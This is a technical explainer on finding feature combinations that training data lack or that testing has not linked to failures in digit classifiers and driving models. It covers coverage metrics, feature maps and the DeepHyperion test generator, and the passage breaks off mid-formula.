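# Feature combinations that training data lack or that testing has not linked to failures, in image classifiers and driving models

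## What it means for a feature combination to be missing, rare or not linked to failures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A small, widely used example takes a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit and returns a label from 0 to 9. In *DeepAtash*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023) trained such a classifier and measured an accuracy of 99.11% on its test images. When they mapped its failures on variants of the digit 5, they found that it was likely to misread those that tilt to the left. They suggest that the cause may be too few left-tilted fives in the training data. This is plausible, but they did not count them.

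The case raises the questions of how a tester can find the combinations of properties that a data set lacks, and whether a model fails more often on those combinations than on others.

An image classifier learns to recognise a 5 from labelled examples rather than from rules that developers write. The classifier is a neural network, a large set of simple numerical units joined by adjustable weights. After each batch of examples, a training algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the network's answers move closer to the labels. The digits come from MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Developers keep the test images out of training and use them to measure accuracy, the share of images that the finished network labels correctly.

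A lane-keeping model learns in much the same way, but it takes a picture from a camera on the car and returns a steering angle instead of a label. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPHYPERION*, trained one on images from a driving simulator, each paired with the angle that the simulator's autopilot chose. The autopilot calculates the best angle from the exact geometry of the road, while the model has only the pictures. All the training images came from 30 randomly generated roads. *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024) gives a driving example that corresponds to the tilted 5, in which a model may steer wrongly on an exceptionally sharp turn if its training data contain too few such turns.

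For a classifier, a misbehaviour is a wrong label on a valid input. For a lane-keeping model, a single wrong steering angle often does no harm, because the model can correct it at the next picture. Testers therefore run whole drives in the simulator and record a misbehaviour when the car leaves its lane.

The last layer of the digit network, the softmax layer, turns ten raw scores into ten positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all ten. The class with the largest number becomes the label, and researchers commonly read the numbers as confidence. The margin is the confidence in the true class minus the highest confidence in any other class, so it is negative when the network is wrong. For an image of a 5, confidences of 0.55 for "5" and 0.40 for "6" give a margin of 0.15, while 0.30 and 0.65 give −0.35.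 The test generators that Zohdinasab and her colleagues built use this margin to judge how close an image is to a misbehaviour.

However, a network can be confidently wrong about a kind of digit that was rare or missing in its training data. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) note in *Operation is the hardest teacher* that confidence is a good guide to correctness only if the training suits the conditions in which people use the model.

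Average accuracy has a different limitation, which is that it can hide a model's complete failure on one kind of input. An accuracy of 99.11% on 10,000 test images means 89 errors. Suppose the test set included 20 thin, left-tilted fives and the classifier misread all of them. Those errors would lower the accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and a developer who looked only at the accuracy could not tell that they were all on the same kind of input. If the test set contained no such fives, the failure would not affect the accuracy at all.

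A small, representative sample of the inputs a model receives in use also does little to reveal failures. Guerriero and colleagues explain that such a sample contains roughly the same share of failures as the inputs it represents, so it contains very few if the model is accurate. Their method deliberately looks for likely failures and then corrects the accuracy estimate for that bias. With the same number of test images, it found 5 to 30 times as many wrong predictions as existing sampling methods. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) presented Detect, a tool that makes fine-grained changes to the features of generated images. Detect also found significant weaknesses in models with high accuracy.

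### Features, cells and feature maps

In this line of research, a feature is a measurable property of an input or of the system's behaviour on that input. Structural features describe the input itself, such as a digit's tilt and the boldness of its strokes, or the number of turns in a road and the sharpness of the tightest one.

Properties of handwritten digits, such as stroke thickness and slant, can be measured in different ways. Zohdinasab and colleagues (2021) measure boldness by counting the pixels brighter than 127 on a scale from 0 to 255. For tilt, they fit a straight line through the non-black pixels and take its slope. Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Morpho-MNIST*, trace the centre line of the stroke and take twice its average distance from the edge as the thickness. They measure slant as an angle of sideways shear, which is positive for digits that lean right and negative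 for digits that lean left.

These measures can disagree. A large digit in thin strokes can have as many bright pixels as a small digit in bold ones. The measures also only partly match human judgement. In the 2021 work, the correlation between the measure and people's ratings was 0.67 for boldness and 0.43 for tilt, so the program will give a different value to some digits that a person would call left-tilted. Whether a combination counts as missing therefore depends on the measure as well as the data.

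Behavioural features describe what the system does with an input. Examples are the car's average distance from the centre of its lane and the variation in its steering angle over a drive. A tester has to run the model to measure these features, because a data set alone does not contain them. They can also change when developers retrain the model, even if the road stays the same.

Choosing between structural and behavioural features involves a trade-off. In the 2021 experiments, a map built from two structural road features (the number of turns and the radius of the tightest one) had no region where failure was highly probable, while some maps that included a behavioural feature did. The researchers concluded that behavioural features may characterise failures better. But part of that advantage may come from how close these features are to the failure itself, since a car that spends the drive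 near the edge of its lane has already come close to leaving it. Structural features are also easier for a developer to act on, for example by collecting more data on sharp turns, whereas driving near the edge is mostly a symptom.

A feature combination is a set of feature values, or ranges of values, that occur together in one input, such as thin strokes and a strong tilt to the left. A feature map shows these combinations in a grid. Each axis is a feature divided into ranges, and each cell stands for one combination.

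*Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) gives an example of a map that places digits in a four-by-four grid. Strokes have more gaps toward the right and are bolder toward the top, so a thin, unbroken 5 goes in the bottom left corner. The classifier misread digits along the whole bottom row, where strokes are thin, and also bold digits with a moderate number of gaps. The second group would be hard to find by looking at either feature alone, since the classifier read other bold digits correctly. Maps for actual testing are finer, often with about 25 ranges on each axis.

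The misbehaviour probability of a cell with several test inputs is the share of those inputs that caused a misbehaviour. A cell is dark if most of its inputs fail, grey if its inputs do not fail often enough for the testers to mark it as error-prone, and white if it contains no inputs.

"Feature map" also has an unrelated meaning. In *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), as in most writing on convolutional networks, it refers to a group of units inside the network whose joint output encodes something like colour or texture.

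### Common features, absent pair

A data set can contain plenty of examples of every feature and still lack a particular pair. Consider an invented set of 1,000 training images of the digit 5:

| | Thin strokes | Bold strokes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Tilted left | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A developer who checks one feature at a time finds 500 thin digits and 300 left-tilted ones, and has no reason to worry. If tilt and thickness were unrelated, about 150 images would be both thin and left-tilted, but none are. This could happen if, for instance, everyone who wrote with a leftward tilt happened to use a thick pen.

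Finer grids make such gaps unavoidable. Two features with 25 ranges each give 625 cells, and a third feature raises that to 15,625. MNIST has an average of 6,000 training images per digit, so for a typical digit, more than 9,000 cells of the three-feature grid would be empty even if every image fell in a different cell. Formal measures of coverage start from counts like these but differ in which combinations they count.

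### No examples, few examples, and no marked failures

The right response to a gap in a map of feature combinations depends on what is missing, and more data is not always the remedy.

A white cell contains no inputs from which to calculate a failure rate. A tester should first ask whether the combination can occur at all. A road without turns cannot have a hairpin bend, so that cell will stay white however much data is collected. Zohdinasab and colleagues faced this problem when they chose white cells as targets for *DeepAtash*, their test generator. They used only white cells next to filled ones, where suitable inputs were more likely to exist. If the combination is possible, the next step is to find or generate examples and run the model on them.

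The meaning of an empty cell also depends on which data set was mapped. The white cells in those experiments were combinations that an earlier test generator had not reached, not necessarily combinations missing from the training data. When Zohdinasab compared the cells filled by training data with those filled by generated tests, the two sets overlapped only partly. A cell can be white on a map of tests even though the training set has examples for it, and the reverse also happens.

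When a feature combination has few test examples, the model's failure rate on it is uncertain. Suppose there are three test images and the model gets all three right. A model that fails on 30% of such images would still pass all three about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), so three correct results are weak evidence that the model is reliable on that combination. More test images of the same kind would give a better estimate. A shortage in the training set is a different problem, because a handful of images among 60,000 may have little influence on the model's weights. The usual response is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on added data.

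A grey cell marks a combination that testing has covered but not linked to failures. The combination may still be unsafe. Some of its inputs may well have failed, but too few to cross the testers' threshold, and the inputs tried so far may be the easy ones. More ordinary examples would probably give the same good results, so the better response is focused test generation, a deliberate search for failing inputs within that cell.

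There is evidence that such hidden failures exist. Zohdinasab ran a test generator that seeks out failures on cells where the MNIST training set contained only digits that the classifier handled correctly. It produced digits that the classifier misread in an average of about 20 to 61 of these cells per run, depending on the pair of features. The numbers were smaller for the driving model, from none to about 10 cells. A clean record is therefore not proof of safety, though the counts don't measure how risky a typical cell of this kind is.

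The categories can overlap. The cell with three correct answers is both rare and grey. In *DeepAtash*, Zohdinasab and colleagues chose grey cells that held fewer inputs than average, so failures in those cells are evidence about thinly tested combinations as well as apparently safe ones.

### The shift from development to operation

A gap in the data does little damage if the missing combination hardly ever comes up. It does more when people use the model in conditions that differ from those in which its developers built and tested it, which researchers call the shift from development to operation, or dev2op shift. A combination that was rare or absent in the training and test data then becomes frequent, and accuracy falls below what the developers measured.

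In the digit example, the classifier makes 89 errors in 10,000 images. Suppose again that it misreads every thin, left-tilted five, and that these account for 20 of the errors. Its accuracy on everything else is about 99.3%. If a new group of users writes so that these fives make up a tenth of all inputs, accuracy drops to about 89%, although the model hasn't changed.

No one has yet tied the failures in the *DeepAtash* experiments to a shift of this kind in real use. Zohdinasab and colleagues had no data from deployed systems, so they simulated the shift by choosing sparsely filled or empty cells and assuming that those combinations had become common.

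Guerriero and colleagues argue that a change in operating conditions is more likely to cause unexpected failures in neural networks than in conventional software. A tester of conventional software can often divide the possible inputs into groups that the program treats alike and try a few from each. A neural network learns its behaviour from training data, and it is hard to say in advance which inputs it will treat alike. Two images of the digit five that differ only in tilt may look equivalent to a tester but get different labels from the network.

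## Counting which combinations a data set lacks

A developer can find many missing combinations without running a model, by recording the feature values of every example in a data set, listing the combinations that could occur, and checking which ones have no examples. The method comes from combinatorial testing, a branch of software testing in which engineers choose test cases so that every small group of settings occurs together at least once. Cody and Freeman (2023) explain in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* that small groups are usually enough because most faults in conventional software involve only two, three or four interacting components. This is less clear for neural networks, and *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, describes it as an assumption of the method.

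### Coverage within one data set

Suppose a developer labels the images in a tiny driving data set with three features: the object (car or pedestrian), the surface (road or snow) and the time (day or night). There are four training images:

- car, road, day
- car, road, night
- pedestrian, road, day
- car, snow, day

Every single value appears at least once, but three pairs are missing:

| Features | Pairs present | Pair missing |
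|---|---|---|
| Object and surface | car-road, car-snow, pedestrian-road | pedestrian-snow |
| Object and time | car-day, car-night, pedestrian-day | pedestrian-night |
| Surface and time | road-day, road-night, snow-day | snow-night |

Combinatorial coverage expresses this as a share. A *t*-way combination is a set of values for *t* different features, so "pedestrian, snow" is a 2-way combination. The *t*-way coverage of a data set D is

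CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where Uₜ is the set of all valid *t*-way combinations, Dₜ is the set of those that appear in D, and the bars stand for the number of items in a set. The example has 1-way coverage of 6/6, 2-way coverage of 9/12 and 3-way coverage of 4/8. On a feature map with two axes, 2-way coverage is simply the share of cells that are not white.

Four better-chosen images would have covered all 12 pairs: car-road-day, car-snow-night, pedestrian-road-night and pedestrian-snow-day. Testers call such a set a covering array. The more features there are, the more images a covering array saves. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with 34 valid test cases, of which nine are enough to cover every valid pair. But a set that covers every pair can still lack many larger combinations. These four images leave out half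 of the triples, including a pedestrian in snow at night.

Covering larger combinations quickly becomes impractical. With *k* features of *v* values each, the number of *t*-way combinations is the number of ways to choose *t* features out of *k*, multiplied by *v* to the power of *t*. Ten features with five values each give 1,125 pairs, 15,000 triples and almost 9.8 million combinations of all ten.

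A coverage figure also depends on how the tester defines the features, so two test sets with 100% pair coverage can differ a great deal in what they contain. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) compares two definitions for models that answer questions about images. If every altered image and every altered question counts as one value, 2-way coverage requires every possible pairing of the two. If the tester splits each alteration into its type and its strength, a smaller set of tests reaches full 2-way coverage, but that set is guaranteed to include only the simpler interactions.

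The definition counts only valid combinations. In the example with 34 valid cases, constraints rule out two of the original 36. If a tester forgets such constraints, the impossible combinations count as gaps and lower the coverage figure.

### Comparing training data with data from use

Many valid combinations may never come up in practice, so the developer may care more about the ones that do. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for this, set difference combinatorial coverage, which compares two data sets with each other. For field data F and training data T,

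SDCCₜ(F, T) = |Fₜ − Tₜ| / |Fₜ|

where Fₜ − Tₜ is the set of combinations that appear in the field data but not in the training data. Despite the name, a high value is bad news. It is 0 if the training data contain every combination from the field and 1 if they contain none.

Suppose the field data for the driving example consist of two images, a pedestrian in snow at night and a car on a road by day. They contain six pairs. The training data have the three pairs from the car image but none of the three from the pedestrian image, so the set difference is 3/6. Reversing the order of the data sets changes the result to 6/9, because six of the nine training pairs are absent from the field data.

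This calculation includes only combinations that someone has observed, so it excludes impossible ones. It also doesn't depend on how often each combination occurs. The result would still be 3/6 if the field data contained a million images of cars and one of a pedestrian. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, lists related measures that account for frequency, and pointwise mutual information compares a pair's frequency with the frequency expected by chance.

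An early application used images of aircraft in California. Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, described a model that learned to detect aircraft from about 22,000 images of the south of the state and did significantly worse on about 10,000 images of the north. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, report that the southern images covered 83% of the possible combinations and the northern ones 93%, although the southern set was about twice as large. The southern set lacked 12% of the combinations in the northern set, while the northern set lacked only 2% of those in the southern set. A model trained on northern images had no such drop on southern ones, so the larger gap in coverage matched the larger loss in performance. However,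 this is only one pair of data sets, and a random guess about which model would lose more performance would have had a 50% chance of being right.

### Maximal uncovered patterns

A full list of missing combinations shows a developer which examples to collect, which a percentage doesn't, but the list is repetitive because each general gap includes many specific ones. A data set without pedestrians in snow, for example, also has none in snow by day or by night. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) therefore lists only the most general missing combinations.

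They describe a gap by a pattern, which fixes the values of some features and has an X for the rest. Pedestrian-snow-X, for instance, stands for pedestrians in snow at any time. The coverage of a pattern P, cov(P), is the number of examples that match it. If that number is below a chosen threshold τ, the pattern is uncovered. Replacing one of the fixed values with an X gives a more general pattern, a parent of P. A maximal uncovered pattern is one for which

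cov(P) < τ, and cov(P′) ≥ τ for every parent P′ of P.

With a threshold of one example, the driving data have seven uncovered patterns, three missing pairs and four missing triples. Each triple contains at least one of the missing pairs, so only three patterns are maximal: pedestrian-snow-X, pedestrian-X-night and X-snow-night. One new image of a pedestrian in snow at night matches all three, which completes 2-way coverage. The three triples that are still missing then become the maximal uncovered patterns.

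The threshold can change the list completely. If the developer requires at least two examples, pedestrians, snow and night each fall short on their own. The combination car-road-day also falls short, with only one image, even though each pair of its features appears in two. Asudeh and colleagues cite a statistical rule of thumb of about 30 examples per group.

No algorithm can guarantee to list all maximal uncovered patterns in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the size of the data), because the list itself can be exponentially long. Asudeh and colleagues prove this with a data set of *n* examples and *n* yes/no features, where *n* is even. Each example has a 1 for a different feature and a 0 for all the others. A pattern that fixes *m* features at 0 matches *n* − *m* examples, since each fixed feature excludes one example. They set the threshold at *n*/2 + 1,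 so a pattern with *n*/2 zeros falls one match short, while each of its parents meets the threshold. Every way of choosing half the features therefore gives a maximal uncovered pattern, as does each of the *n* ways of fixing a single feature at 1. With 20 examples there are 184,776 such patterns, and with 40 there are about 138 billion.

The search is usually easier on real data, and it can skip many patterns. Fixing another value never increases the number of matches, so any pattern more specific than an uncovered one is also uncovered and needs no check. Even so, a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 features had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns at a threshold of 50. Most fixed five or six values. Fewer than forty fixed two values and only one fixed a single value, so a developer who cares mainly about large gaps has a manageable list.

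Finding the smallest set of new examples that closes the chosen gaps is also hard. Asudeh and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it exactly unless P = NP. A greedy method gives a good approximation by repeatedly picking the combination that matches the most remaining patterns and crossing those patterns off. In one of their examples, three new combinations were enough to cover six patterns. Someone who knows the subject has to write rules that exclude impossible combinations, such as pregnant men.

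Asudeh and colleagues also tested whether closing a gap helps a model, using a table of criminal records rather than images. The table covered 6,889 people by sex, age, race and marital status. With a threshold of ten, every single value had enough examples, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which were pairs. They trained a simple classifier to predict who had reoffended, leaving all Hispanic women out of the training data. Its accuracy was 76% overall but below 50% on 20 Hispanic women. Adding up to 80 records of Hispanic women to the training data raised their accuracy and left the overall figure unchanged. Each of the 20 test cases accounts for five percentage points, so the exact figures are imprecise. Accuracy also varied between groups left out of the training data. It was 39% for women in the "other races" category and 59% for men in that category. Asudeh and colleagues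 attribute the difference to how closely each group resembled the people who remained in the data.

### How uneven real image collections are

Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, counted pairs in several public image collections. One half of each pair is a class, such as a bird species, and the other half is a concept, such as a visible attribute of the bird. Their class-concept coverage is the share of a class's training images that show the concept:

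C(y, k) = (images of class y that show concept k) / (images of class y)

The overall frequency of a concept is the average of its frequencies within each class, weighted by class size, so a concept can be common overall and still be almost absent from one class.

| Collection | Training images | Class-concept pairs | Pairs in under 5% of the class's images | Pairs with no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
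| CelebA (celebrity faces, blond or not) | 162,770 | 78 | 26.9% | 0% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 5,394 | 62,400 | 67.2% | 53.9% |
| Derm7pt (skin lesions) | 413 | 56 | 33.9% | 12.5% |

The same percentage represents very different numbers of images in the two data sets. CUB has about 27 training images per species, so for a typical species "under 5%" means one image or none. In CelebA, the larger of the two classes has at least 81,385 images, so a concept that appears in 4% of them has more than 3,000 examples. Ahammed and colleagues acknowledge that some of the empty CUB pairs may be impossible combinations rather than shortages, but they include them in the count.

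Ahammed and colleagues then tested whether a network represents the rare pairs less well. They took representations, the sets of numbers a network uses to encode images internally, from DINOv3, a network trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. They trained a simple classifier to recognise each concept from these representations and scored it with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed concepts and false alarms. The quarter of pairs with the highest coverage scored higher than the quarter with the lowest, by 0.087 on CelebA, 0.030 on CUB and 0.051 on Derm7pt. Extra training with concept labels did not close the gap. Part of the gap may come from the metric, because F1 tends to be lower for concepts that are also scarce in the test images.

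A controlled experiment on CUB gives a better test of cause and effect. Ahammed and colleagues chose 24 pairs that had enough training and test images, then removed the training evidence for them in steps until none was left. Each species and attribute still appeared in other pairs. With ordinary concept training, the score fell from 0.675 with all the examples to 0.665 with none. With the four other training methods, it rose by 0.003 to 0.012. All these changes are small compared with the uncertainty of about 0.04 in each score. The experiment doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that uneven coverage degrades representations. Removing the examples may have had little effect because DINOv3 had already learned most of what it needed.

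### Whether coverage gaps anticipate errors

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a 2022 paper with the same title as the 2024 talk, Cody, Lanus and colleagues compared coverage with accuracy on MNIST digits. They trained a classifier on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They used four features: the digit itself, whether it contains a closed loop, its average brightness (grouped into four ranges), and its region on a five-by-five map. The map came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them.

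| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from test | Accuracy on images with no missing pair | Accuracy on images with a missing pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

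The share of test pairs absent from training, the natural measure of a gap in the training data, barely changed while accuracy collapsed. The share of training pairs absent from the rotated digits rose steadily, but this indicates that the inputs have changed and doesn't count what the training data lack.

Coverage did better at sorting individual images. At every angle, the classifier was less accurate on images with at least one missing pair. Yet most of its errors were on images whose pairs all appeared in the training data (the figures imply more than nine in ten at 30 degrees and about two thirds at 90 degrees). The accuracy comparison also mixes different digits, and a digit that changes more under rotation may both land in a new region of the map and be harder to read.

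The result depended heavily on the choice of features. Without the autoencoder region, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotating a digit hardly changes its loops or brightness. A count can reveal a gap only in features that someone has measured. One feature was the correct digit, so a developer would have to label new images before counting their combinations. The digit also determines whether there is a loop, so 10 of the 20 digit-loop pairs can never occur.

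Cody and Freeman looked for a more general link in six public data sets of tabular measurements on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three kinds of classifier and separated the test items each one got right from those it got wrong. Then they calculated the share of training combinations absent from each group. The two shares differed in almost every case, and the researchers concluded that coverage can be used to predict errors.

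However, the two groups differ in size, and a smaller group contains fewer combinations regardless of which items are in it. The rice test sets had 762 items, so a classifier with 88% accuracy gets about 671 right and 91 wrong. Even 91 randomly chosen items would lack more of the training combinations than the other 671. Consistent with this, Cody and Freeman found larger differences for more accurate classifiers, whose groups of errors are smaller. The calculation also requires knowing which answers were wrong, so it cannot predict errors on new inputs.

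The researchers mainly asked whether the difference grows with metric learning, which transforms the features so that items of different classes lie further apart. They compared the best of three such methods with the original features on six data sets, for combinations of two, three and four features. The difference was larger in 10 of the 18 cases, about the same in five, and smaller in all three cases for the rice data set. The comparison gave metric learning an advantage, because the methods learned from all the data, including the labels of the test items. The new features are also harder to act on, as combinations of learned features generally are, because a gap in them doesn't correspond to an instruction such as "collect more pedestrians at night".

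### Choosing new data by coverage

Developers can also use coverage to decide which examples to add, but results so far are mixed. When Cody and colleagues fine-tuned their digit classifier only on rotated images containing pairs missing from the training data, its accuracy did not improve. Mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Sampling from every region of the map that contained such an image worked better. The researchers suggest that isolated edge cases distort the network's boundary between classes. For the aircraft images, however, Lanus and colleagues report that a few images chosen for their missing combinations improved the model more than the same number of random ones.

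In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) used missing combinations to choose which items in six tabular data sets people should label next. An existing method that picks the items about which a group of models is least certain came first most often, in seven trials. A method that combined coverage with a model's uncertainty came first in six.

If nobody has labelled the relevant features, a developer can instead try to choose images that cover a network's representation, so that every image in the pool is similar to a chosen one. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They chose 100 training images without looking at the labels. The images chosen for coverage included about 78 of the classes and gave an accuracy of 41%, compared with about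 65 classes and 27% for images chosen at random.

The same method failed when the pool contained bad data. Bai and Zhi added outliers with random labels until these made up 30% of the pool. Because the coverage method favors varied examples, 97% of the examples it selected were these outliers, and accuracy fell to about 1%, no better than guessing. Discarding the less typical half of the pool before applying the method raised accuracy to 39%.

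The coverage method also failed on Waterbirds, where waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. A classifier can do well on most of these images by looking at the background, so the unusual pairings matter most. But Bai and Zhi's representation sorted images mainly by background and did not separate the four groups formed by pairing bird and background. Even with 100 images, the method represented only about two of the four groups. With 20 images, accuracy on the worst group was 21% to 23%, compared with 36% when images were chosen at random and 43% when equal numbers of each kind of bird were chosen. Choosing equally from the four true groups gave 67%, but this requires labelled backgrounds.

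## Mapping where a model fails by generating test inputs

Counting the missing combinations doesn't show whether a model would fail on them, because the data set has no such inputs to test. DeepHyperion, a test generator that Zohdinasab and colleagues presented in 2021, creates these inputs. They tried it on a classifier of handwritten digits and a lane-keeping model in a driving simulator. DeepHyperion makes small changes to existing digits or roads and runs the model on each new version. For every feature combination it reaches, the matching cell of a feature map stores the input on which the model performed worst. Later tools such as DeepAtash built on this work.

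### Counting neurons instead of features

Several earlier test generators judged their own thoroughness by what happened inside the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which corresponds to the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes. For a test set T and a threshold t,

NC(T, t) = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

The 10,000 MNIST test images activated between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three digit-recognition networks, leaving room for further tests to activate more. Researchers hoped that tests that activated more neurons would also reveal more failures.

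*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined whether test sets with higher neuron coverage expose more failures, using 2,095 generated test sets for eight networks, including digit classifiers and driving models. The researchers altered images slightly to fool each network, and pushed some test sets towards higher coverage than others. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of successful alterations, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) likewise found that neuron coverage and several refinements of it were poor indicators of how many faults a test set reveals.

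It is still unclear how useful newer coverage measures are. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that the value of one leading measure can differ by up to 10% when the same tests run in a different order. For language models, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Antidote or Placebo?* that inputs that cause errors add only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise.

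Even a reliable count of activated neurons would be hard to act on, because a developer who learns that a fifth of the neurons stayed inactive still doesn't know which kinds of digits or roads to collect data on. Zohdinasab and colleagues gave this as their main reason for mapping features that people can interpret.

### How people chose the features

Three researchers began by examining 30 MNIST images, with two people assigned to each image. They tagged any property that seemed relevant and rated it on a five-point scale, for example from very thin to very bold strokes. Then they met to resolve disagreements and settle the definitions, and at this meeting they first raised tilt as a property. Afterwards they rated another 600 images, one person per image. Four researchers followed the same procedure with 40 generated roads and then another 400.

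They also needed a formula for each feature so that a program could place new inputs on the map. They wrote several candidate formulas and compared each with the human ratings using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 or −1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. The best formula for each feature was as follows.

| Feature | Measure | Pilot ratings within one point of each other | Correlation with ratings |
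|---|---|---|---|
| Digit: boldness | Number of bright pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Digit: discontinuity | Total length of the gaps between pieces of the digit | 100% | 0.90 |
| Digit: tilt | Slope of a line fitted through the digit | Not in the pilot | 0.43 |
| Digit: smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |
| Road: smoothness | Radius of the tightest turn | 95.8% | 0.58 |
| Road: complexity | Number of turns of more than 5 degrees | 87.5% | 0.63 |
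| Road: orientation | Number of compass sectors, out of 36, in which the road points | 89.5% | 0.66 |

They dropped digit smoothness because no measure of it matched the ratings. The ratings themselves were probably the problem. Two people choosing at random on a five-point scale land within one point of each other 52% of the time, so 66% agreement shows little shared judgement for a formula to reproduce.

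For driving, they also used the car's average distance from the lane centre and its steering variation, two behavioural features from an earlier study of driving quality. They didn't compare these features with human ratings.

This procedure relies on people who know the subject. *TopoMap* (2025) criticises how much expertise this requires and automates the choice that people would otherwise make.

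### Digits and roads that a program can edit

Random changes to the pixels of a 5 mostly produce specks and smudges, and rarely a thinner or more tilted 5. DeepHyperion therefore uses a tracing program to convert the 28 by 28 pixel image into Bézier curves, which are smooth curves whose shape depends on a few control points. It then moves control points and redraws the image from the changed curves. Small moves bend the stroke but keep it smooth.

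The description of a road is a list of points along its centre line, which the program joins with another kind of smooth curve. A starting road has ten points, 25 metres apart. Only the centre line varies. Every road is flat, has two lanes and runs through grass on a clear day, so the maps of this driving model contain no evidence about rain, darkness or other traffic.

Both descriptions come from DeepJanus, an earlier test generator that Riccio and Tonella built to find the boundary between correct behaviour and failure (*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, 2020). DeepHyperion checks that every edited road fits inside a square of fixed size, doesn't cross itself and has different start and end points. A digit's control points must stay within the image.

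These checks don't guarantee a realistic input. Riccio and Tonella found that almost all the boundary roads of a well-trained driving model broke American highway design guidelines. Some of the digits on the boundary of their better classifier were hard even for people to read. DeepHyperion uses the same kinds of edits and counts every variant of a 5 as a 5, so some of the failures on its maps may be inputs that a model doesn't need to handle.

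### The search

The search method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) developed for problems such as robot design in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. In a search for fast robots, MAP-Elites returns the fastest one it can find for each combination of height and weight, including combinations for which even the best robot is slow. An ordinary optimisation method might return only the fastest robot overall. Mouret and Clune called MAP-Elites an illumination algorithm because it shows how good a solution can be for each combination of features. DeepHyperion uses the same approach to search for bad behaviour.

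In the digit experiments, the search began with 900 randomly chosen fives from the MNIST test set. DeepHyperion placed them on the map and picked 800 that lay far apart as its starting set. Where several shared a cell, it kept only the one closest to failure. It then repeated these steps until time ran out:

1. Pick a filled cell at random, with the same chance for each.
2. Copy the input in that cell and shift its control points slightly.
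3. Check that the copy is valid and differs from the original. If not, try another change.
4. Run the model on the copy, score its behaviour and measure its features to find its cell.
5. If that cell is empty, or holds a better-behaved input, put the copy there. Otherwise leave the map as it is.

The program changes some control points and then checks which cell the result belongs to, because it can't directly generate a thin, left-tilted 5. This is one reason to search all the cells together, since changing an input from one cell may produce an input for another. The random choice in the first step also matters, because a search that always continued from the input on which the model did worst could stay in one corner of the map.

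To find the cell, DeepHyperion converts each feature value into a whole number:

xᵢ = ⌊αᵢ · fᵢ⌋

Here fᵢ is the input's value for feature i, αᵢ is a scaling constant that the tester chooses, and the brackets mean rounding down. If a feature ranges from 0 to 2 and the tester wants about 100 divisions, α is 50. A value of 1.37 then gives the index 68. The map grows when the search finds values outside its current range.

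After the search, a second formula redraws the map with a chosen number of divisions G, so that testers can compare different runs and tools:

xᵢ′ = ⌊G · (fᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)⌋

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values across all the runs being compared. If the digits have between 0 and 207 bright pixels and G is 25, a digit with 100 bright pixels gets the index 12. One unusually bold digit would stretch the range and widen every cell, so cell counts from separate studies aren't directly comparable.

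### Scoring how close an input is to failure

The search needs a score that changes gradually, because a pass/fail result doesn't show which correctly handled input is closer to failing. For digits, the score is the network's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit. If a cell holds a 5 with a score of 0.15, a variant in the same cell with a score of 0.05 replaces it. A later variant with a score of −0.35, which the network misclassifies, then replaces that one.

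For driving, the score is the smallest distance between the car and the edge of its lane during the whole drive:

score = min (w/2 − d)

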